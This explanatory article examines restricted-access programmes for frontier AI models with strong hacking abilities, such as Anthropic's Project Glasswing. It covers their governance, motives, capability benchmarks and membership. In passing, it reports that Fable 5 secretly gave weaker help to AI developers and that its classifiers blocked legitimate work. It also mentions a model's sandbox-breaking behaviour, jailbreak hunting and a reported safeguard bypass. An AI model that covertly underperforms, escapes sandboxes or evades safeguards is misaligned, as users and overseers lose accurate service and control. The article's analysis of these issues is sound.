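# Restricted-access industry groups for frontier AI: why they form, how they are run and what members gain

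## What a restricted-access group is

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The model could find flaws in software and work out how to attack them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to eleven named organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their code. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the scheme.

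A restricted-access group is a set of organisations with access to, or information about, frontier AI capabilities that others lack. Project Glasswing is one example. Some of these groups consist of one company's chosen customers. Others bring rival developers together to exchange safety research, and since June 2026 the US government has also approved lists of recipients. Journalists and officials use much the same words for all of them ("partners", "consortium", "trusted access"), although who can admit or expel members differs from group to group.

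### Frontier models, vulnerabilities and dual use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability available at the time. Because that level keeps rising, a definition needs a fixed comparison, and published definitions differ. When four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, they defined frontier models in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that covers only the newest model to surpass all others. The Forum's later definition, in *Our mission*, covers any general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum chose this looser wording so that more companies could take part, and a developer a few months behind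 the leader still qualifies.

The US government uses a third test. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on a classified assessment of the models' cyber abilities. So a model could lead every public ranking and still fall outside the category, and a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

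Cyber ability matters so much here because of what these models can do with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine. An exploit is the working method or code that turns such a flaw into an attack.

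A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so users have no fix to install. Statistics on real attacks use the word more narrowly, for flaws already under attack on the day of disclosure. People dealing with a flaw can request a number for it from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for disclosed vulnerabilities, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same flaw. CVE totals are a poor measure of how many flaws exist, because a company that finds and fixes a flaw in its own private code usually does not request a number.

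Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers. Both read the code, find a fault and often build an exploit to check that the fault is real. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker breaks in. A developer therefore cannot easily remove only the harmful part of the skill. It can block most security work for everyone, including honest defenders. Anthropic does roughly this in the models it sells to the public, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Alternatively, a developer can keep the skill in the model and choose who may use it, which creates a restricted-access group.

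### Three arrangements under one name

Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* called the project an "industry consortium", which suggests that companies run it together. Only one of the three common arrangements for restricted-access groups fits that description.

In an access programme, a single developer owns the model, admits each member by separate agreement and writes the rules. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, both began this way. OpenAI's programme gives users who pass identity checks a model with fewer restrictions on security work. The two differed greatly in size, though a larger intake doesn't give members more say. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI meant to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of security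 teams, while about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview.

An industry body is run by its members. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit in the US tax category for trade associations, and its member firms pay for it and send representatives to its operating board. On a 2024 membership page, the Forum asks applicants for evidence that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and for at least three years of financial support. Members share research, recommended practices and information about risks, but not their models.

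Under a government-approved list, the state decides who may receive a private company's model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the clearest case. On 26 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could supply its newer model, Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence to more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex to his letter. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

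Lutnick's letter called the recipients "trusted partners", a term that Executive Order 14409 had used three weeks earlier without defining it. The order describes a voluntary procedure in which developers offer their models and choose the partners together with the government, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. The June list, however, was based on export controls, which are mandatory.

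| Arrangement | Who owns the capability | Who admits members | Who sets the rules | Who can expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access programme (Project Glasswing, Daybreak) | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, by switching off access |
| Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) | Each member owns its own models | The body, under published criteria | The members, through their board | Presumably the board |
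| Government-approved list (June 2026 annex) | The developer | The US Commerce Department | The department decides who may have the model; the developer sets the terms of use | The department, by withdrawing permission; the developer, by ending service |

Project Glasswing is a supplier with many separate partners. Anthropic's launch announcement provides for no board, charter or vote. Anthropic set the price that participants would pay once its free credits ran out, and when it added about 150 organisations in June, it required each to meet Anthropic's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The partners undertook to share lessons with one another as far as they could, but they made their own decisions about the work. JPMorganChase's head of information security, for example, promised a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed. Anthropic suggested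 that an independent body with public and private members might be the right home for such projects in the medium term.

Google has a different role in each kind of group. It helped found the Frontier Model Forum, whose board is made up of members' representatives. In Project Glasswing it is a customer and a reseller, since participants can use the model through Google's cloud. If Google dislikes a Glasswing rule, it can complain or leave.

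The boundaries have since become less clear. In October 2026 Anthropic folded Project Glasswing into a larger verification programme with three access tiers, which lift some safeguards in return for stricter checks. The top tier is still one company's programme, but according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic now reviews applicants for it in collaboration with the US government.

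### Two precedents

Developers were holding models back well before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version, citing "malicious applications of the technology" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It then released the model in stages, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the gaps left time to study risks and benefits before the next size was released.

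GPT-2 had a small restricted-access group. In August 2019 OpenAI named four research organisations that were analysing the unreleased full model, including Cornell University and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI gave the small size of the last increase as a reason to publish the full model. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had already released larger models. Some people have since cited the episode as an example of caution, while others have mocked it as marketing. It is unclear which view is fairer, because the evidence would look much the same whether the model was harmless or the release was well managed.

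Once a developer publishes a model, even in stages, anyone who downloads it can copy it, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. For that reason, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure and proposes structured access instead, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it without giving them a copy. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose and with which abilities switched on. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls.

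Shevlane argues against relying on disclosure alone because there is no safe amount of "how to" knowledge to share between none and all of it. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and have the full chatbot. With a hosted model, the developer can give different users different levels of access, monitor what they do and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. The access programmes of 2026 use all three controls.

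He also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers who have a commercial interest in the outcome. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access, and that open release lets people use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. His point about open release is a good one, but it does little for an organisation that a developer has turned away. Outside standards depend on somebody building the framework for them, and Project Glasswing started without one.

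Computer security has an older precedent, the embargo list, whose members learn of a flaw before the public so that they can prepare fixes. One such list, linux-distros, serves the makers of Linux distributions, which are packaged versions of the Linux operating system. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, whoever reports a flaw proposes a date for making it public, at most 14 days ahead and preferably fewer than seven. Until then, members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their most essential infrastructure. They may share it only with colleagues who need it for that work, and they must report any leak. Afterwards, the reporter must publish enough detail for non-members to fix their own systems.

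Admission follows nine published criteria. A distribution needs users outside its own organisation. It also needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because a slow vendor would waste a head start of a week or two. Somebody already on the list, or a long-standing and unaffiliated participant in the public oss-security mailing list, must vouch for the applicant, and each request is discussed on that public list. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing without an equivalent of the public discussion or the fixed expiry date.

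Embargoes also leave some companies out. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in most modern processors that could let one customer of a shared cloud service read another's passwords. Leaks led to their disclosure on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned, according to Canalys' *Cloud service providers face Meltdown and Spectre*. Virtualization Review's *Processor security flaw prompts assurances from top cloud providers* (2018) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known beforehand and had been protecting their systems, and that Amazon had only a small share of its rented machines left to protect. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, was still investigating. SecurityWeek reported that DigitalOcean blamed the chipmaker Intel's embargo for keeping it from working out sooner whether it was affected. The complaint and the larger firms' reports of their readiness are the companies'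 own accounts, but some firms had a head start over others competing for the same customers.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- February 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rates as high-capability in cybersecurity, as recounted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.
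- March 2026: Fortune magazine reveals the existence of Mythos.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing.
- 14 April 2026: OpenAI adds higher tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top.
- 2 June 2026: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, on the day of Executive Order 14409.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards, alongside Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026).
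- 12 June 2026: Anthropic disables both models for all customers after a US export-control directive, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- 26 June 2026: The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions.
- 30 June 2026: The department lifts the controls on both models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
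- 6 October 2026: Anthropic merges Project Glasswing into its three-tier Cyber Verification Program.

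## Why developers restrict a model to a group

In April 2026 Anthropic gave two reasons for not releasing Mythos Preview to the public. It said that defenders needed time to fix their software before attackers had a comparable model, and that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for general release. Critics suspected other motives: that Anthropic was short of computing power, wanted to attract large customers, feared rivals would copy the model, and wanted publicity and influence in Washington.

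Any of these motives would have led Anthropic to do much the same thing in April, so the launch alone can't show which mattered. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence, because the motives imply different choices about who gets access, what they pay and when the restriction ends. Nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic put a version of the model on general sale at a much lower price, and by November it had cut the price again.

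### A head start for defenders

At the launch Anthropic argued that the same hacking skills would soon spread to other developers' models, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". If the people who maintain important software get such a model first, they can fix many of its flaws before anyone exploits them. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

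The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later applied similar reasoning to AI in general. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

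How much a head start helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world's software holds N = 1,000 flaws that a model like Mythos Preview could find, and that defenders fix the remaining flaws at a continuous rate of d per month. After a head start of T months, N × e^(-dT) flaws are left, where e is about 2.718. If d = 0.2, defenders fix about 18% of the flaws in the first month and 18% of the rest in the second.

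After T months attackers get an equivalent model and search at rate a. Each remaining flaw is now the object of a race, and the attackers' chance of winning it is their share of the combined speed, a/(a+d). Multiplying the two parts gives the number of flaws that attackers reach first:

N × e^(-dT) × a/(a+d)

With a = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Head start (T) | Fast fixing (d = 0.2) | Slow fixing (d = 0.05) |
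|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 800 |
| 2 months | 335 | 724 |
| 12 months | 45 | 439 |

A two-month head start keeps 165 flaws out of attackers' hands when fixing is fast and only 76 when it is slow. Faster fixing clears more flaws during the head start and beats attackers to more of them afterwards. Slow fixers would need a head start of more than nine months to do as well as fast fixers with none. An access programme therefore gains little from its exclusivity if its members find flaws faster than they can patch them. Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck.

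The illustration overstates the benefit of restricted access in some ways. It assumes that every defender is a member. If only half of the flaws are in members' code and everyone else fixes flaws at the slow rate, attackers reach 530 flaws first after a two-month head start, compared with 335 if all defenders are members. It also treats a flaw as gone once someone has fixed it, although customers still have to install the fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic found Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Publishing a patch can therefore help attackers target machines whose owners are slow to update.

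### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

Members have a head start only if they have something that attackers lack. Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, denied that they did in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He also found the published results odd and complained that Anthropic refused to release the details, so outsiders had to take its word.

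The complaint about data is fair, but it also weakens his denial because, as one of his readers pointed out, someone who lacks the data can't show that the claim is false either. Anthropic had offered a partial check. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint from April. A match would prove that Anthropic knew of the flaw then, but it wouldn't show whether a cheaper model would have found it too.

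Much of the sceptics' evidence on cheaper models came from one test, which Schneier and several other critics cited, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, who works at the security company AISLE, took flaws Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one small model reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, while another labelled the code robust.

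Isolating the code beforehand made the models' task much easier, because a real search has to find the faulty function among what may be hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show open models finding and attacking such a flaw from start to finish. After a reader raised another problem, he also gave the models the corrected FreeBSD code. Only one of the six models in that rerun recognised it as safe on all three attempts, while the others reported a flaw at least once. A maintainer who received such reports in bulk would soon stop reading them. Fort's company, AISLE, also sells a system for finding flaws that can run on different companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

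In June, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had presented together. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models level, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the older benchmarks had become too easy to separate them.

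Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. Disclosed vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations had risen steeply since April, but so had spending on the search, since Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The best single test was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than its predecessors. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

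Government testers found the same split. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's first results, from two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level ones. The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and did not penalise moves that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

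In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared several models directly for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. CAISI also ran its own set of capture-the-flag problems, CTF-Archive. It turned off the developers' outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

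| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench by many times the margin of error. GPT-5.5 came out ahead on CTF-Archive, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Schneier's flat denial was about finding flaws, where the evidence is thin on both sides, and does not apply to the skill on which Mythos Preview clearly stood out.

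Fort observed that defenders need complete exploits far less often than they need reliable ways to find, rank and fix flaws. If he is right, Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at the task attackers care about most. That strengthens the case for keeping the model from the public, but it weakens the argument for giving members a head start, since they may not have needed this particular model to protect themselves.

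### How long the lead lasted

On 30 April, a little over three weeks after the launch, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

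Anthropic then moved ahead again. CyberScoop reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also got through Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed. GPT-5.5 now finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits less than three months after Anthropic announced it, according to OpenAI's own ExploitBench results. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reproduces these results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5%, Mythos Preview 74.2% and Mythos 5 78%. The scores are not comparable with CAISI's because the set-up was different.

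Open-weight models are a better measure of the danger that the head start was meant to guard against than a second American company with its own safeguards, because users can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It cautioned that the estimate did not predict how soon an open-weight model would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

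The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a hundred days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above every earlier open-weight model and well below the best closed ones. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In the 41 cases, it never reached arbitrary code execution, the worst outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading closed models reached it in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

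The security company Irregular reported a similar result in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 kept long attacks going more reliably than earlier open-weight models but solved none of the problems in the hardest set.

The length of the lead depends on the task. For taking over a small, poorly defended network, it lasted a little over three months before an open-weight model could sometimes do the same. For full browser exploits, the lead was still intact in late July. With a three-month lead in the illustration, attackers reach 274 flaws first if fixing is fast and 689 if it is slow. Anthropic estimated that many companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months, a window that opens only in December 2026. The estimate was already too long for its nearest competitor when Anthropic published it.

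### Safeguards that were not ready

If a developer could reliably block harmful requests, it could sell even a dangerous model to anyone. In April Anthropic said it hoped eventually to release models like Mythos to all its users, and planned to test new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Such safeguards would have to stop attackers without blocking legitimate security work.

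Seven days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said the timing reflected the company's greater confidence in its guardrails.

Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past all the safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one during a short test.

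The details of Fable 5 partly reconcile the two June statements, which look contradictory. Anthropic made the safeguards stronger by making them less precise. It set the classifiers to block broadly, knowing they would also block legitimate work, and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model as well. The public got the model's general abilities, and Project Glasswing's members kept the version with the cyber safeguards lifted.

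The strongest evidence that the concern about safeguards was real is that Anthropic restricted only the dangerous abilities once it could separate them from the rest. A company that was mainly short of computing power, or mainly afraid of being copied, would have had little reason to do that. By November the safeguards had become less crude, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the protection was just as robust.

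It is unclear whether the first version was robust enough. Anthropic believed the US government issued its export-control directive of 12 June because officials thought someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

### Capacity, customers and copying

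In *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), published a week after the April launch, The Economist set out the commercial case for restricting access to a model. Developers were short of computing power, and Anthropic had recently had to limit customers' use of Claude at busy times. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, which suggested that it was far more expensive to run. A closed list let Anthropic add customers only as capacity allowed.

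Anthropic may have restricted Mythos partly because it lacked the capacity to serve it widely. Before the launch, it called the model "very expensive to serve", according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz in *Jevons to Veblen*. Schneier, quoted in FT Chinese's *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, said that Anthropic could not have met demand without restricting access. In May the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote that the accusation that capacity was a motive was growing louder, though Anthropic maintained that safety was its only motive.

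The price history gives a partial test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could buy it | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing participants, once free credits ran out | $25 / $125 |
| June | Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 / $50 |
| June | Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing participants | $10 / $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Anyone | $8 / $40 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations approved for access | $8 / $40 |

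Anthropic cut its price by 60% on the day it opened sales to everyone in June, which a company in a severe shortage does not usually do. By then it had either made the model much cheaper to run or found more computing power, so capacity could have been a real constraint in April that had eased two months later. Capacity was still limited, however. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for what they used until capacity improved.

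That arrangement shows how Anthropic rations use when capacity is the acknowledged problem. It used charges and time limits, with no vetting. A shortage in April could explain why the list was short, but not why Anthropic filled it with operating-system makers, security companies and maintainers of open-source software and paid for much of their use. Anthropic has not published what Mythos Preview cost to run or how much spare capacity the company had that month, so it is unclear how much the shortage mattered.

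One argument for restriction is that it attracts customers, because those left out want access. The Economist reported that an Asian bank's board called in its chief executive, days after the launch, to explain how the bank could get into Project Glasswing. Restriction also weakens companies that stand between the developer and its customers. Cursor, a coding tool, lets businesses switch between developers' models, but it can't offer one it can't obtain, so some customers may move to Anthropic's Claude Code. AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos* added that selective release helps a developer's products for large companies stand out.

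Anthropic has charged the same for the restricted version as for the public one since June, which suggests that it is not selling exclusivity. Its June expansion also gave priority to water, power and healthcare organisations, some of them non-profits, whose failure could affect very large numbers of people. But by November, customers on its enterprise plan could use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme. Help Net Security's account suggests that being a large customer was enough to get this limited access.

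Preventing copying is the commercial motive that Anthropic states most openly. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, getting some of the ability at a fraction of the cost. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic complained in February of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by three Chinese laboratories. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that free competitors then imitate.

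Anthropic presents copying as a safety problem too, since a copy may lack safeguards. This makes it hard to separate fear of copying from fear of misuse as motives for restricting access. Fable 5 had classifiers against both distillation and hacking, so either motive would have led Anthropic to open access on the same day. The protections have since become stricter, and Anthropic reported that techniques now built into Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

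Another of Fable 5's limits looked more like protection from competitors. At launch, the model secretly gave weaker help to people building frontier AI models. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and it estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Anthropic changed the rule after developers protested, so that Fable 5 tells users when it declines such a request or passes it to a weaker model. Even the revised rule limited what rivals could build with a product on general sale, a much broader restriction than keeping hacking tools from criminals.

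Restriction may have protected Anthropic from copying, but Kimi K3's weakness at exploits doesn't prove it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. A model trained on the answers of public models would see few working exploits, because the public versions block them. But Moonshot AI may simply have put less effort into that skill, and the test scores can't show which explanation is right.

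### Reputation and standing with governments

Calling a product too dangerous to sell can also advertise it. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey count such announcements among the techniques of "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old name for marketing by alarm. They argue that AI developers carry heavy debts and have no lasting technical advantage over one another, so they need to be seen to lead. Anthropic had a particular reason to care about its image in the spring of 2026 because, according to Fortune, it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5.

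The announcement reached people in power. After it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell summoned America's biggest banks to discuss the risks that AI posed to their security. Anthropic was also open about its interest in governments. In the launch text, it mentioned continuing talks with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI, and invited other developers to help set standards for the industry.

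Outside tests suggest that the restriction was not purely a publicity stunt. AISI and CAISI ran their own benchmarks, and the results supported Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to develop exploits. The public evidence that it could find flaws was weaker than the headlines implied, and to that extent Schneier was right to criticize journalists who repeated Anthropic's claims. It is hard to judge Anthropic's sincerity from the money it committed. Its $100 million was in credits at its own list price, which presumably cost it less than that to provide, and its $4 million in cash donations to open-source groups was small for a company of its size.

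As a way of winning favour in Washington, the strategy had an obvious drawback. Anthropic had told officials that the model's abilities threatened national security, so it was badly placed to object when the government acted on that view in June. In Stratechery, Thompson took up the cynics' question of why, if Mythos was so dangerous, Anthropic released Fable at all and fought a government that was doing what the company seemed to want. He answered that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and that it is "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" how often they suit its business. If he is right, evidence that Anthropic profits from a restriction does not show that the danger is invented.

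## How members are chosen

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing before the public knew the programme existed, so outsiders could not apply. Many of those members had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026.

Anthropic named twelve launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes them as leading suppliers of technology that other companies rely on, from operating systems and browsers to cloud computing.

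### From twelve partners to about 200

Anthropic did not name the more than 40 other organisations that got access at the launch, but some of their names became public. Ko (2026), in *SK Telecom Moves to Join Anthropic's 'Glasswing' Security Consortium*, put the total at 52 members in early June and listed the UK's AI Security Institute among them.

IBM (2026) announced its membership on 19 May. It said it had already been finding and fixing flaws in widely used software as part of the programme, so it had joined earlier and may have been one of the unnamed organisations from April.

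In late April Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more companies, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others.

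Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new partners, though a spokesperson said they included government organisations. The names in the table come from members, governments and the press. Several come from Financial Times reporting, as relayed by Digital Today and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

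| Organisation | How the name came out | Reported stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) | A South Korean ministry official confirmed it in early June | None |
| SK Telecom | Its own statement, 4 June | Investor since 2023 |
| Samsung Electronics and SK hynix | Press reports, which neither had confirmed by early June | Investors in the May 2026 funding round |
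| BT | Its own statement, 8 June | None |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | ENISA confirmed an offer on 1 June; the European Commission later confirmed access | None |
| NATO and Okta, a maker of login software | Press reports, 2 June | None |
| Four Indian government bodies | Press report, 7 June | None |

These dozen or so names, out of 150, are not a random sample, because journalists had more reason to look for an investor or a foreign government than for a water company.

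### What Anthropic was looking for

In April Anthropic's only stated criterion was that a member built or maintained critical software infrastructure. In June it added that a successful attack on any member's codebase could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

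The estimate covers only "most" members, so it cannot have been a minimum for joining. It also seems to include people who depend on a member indirectly. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations run, so even a small company could reach the estimated figure if its customers included enough hospitals or governments. In a statement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, SK Telecom described itself as serving "tens of millions of people", so its own customers alone fall short of 100 million.

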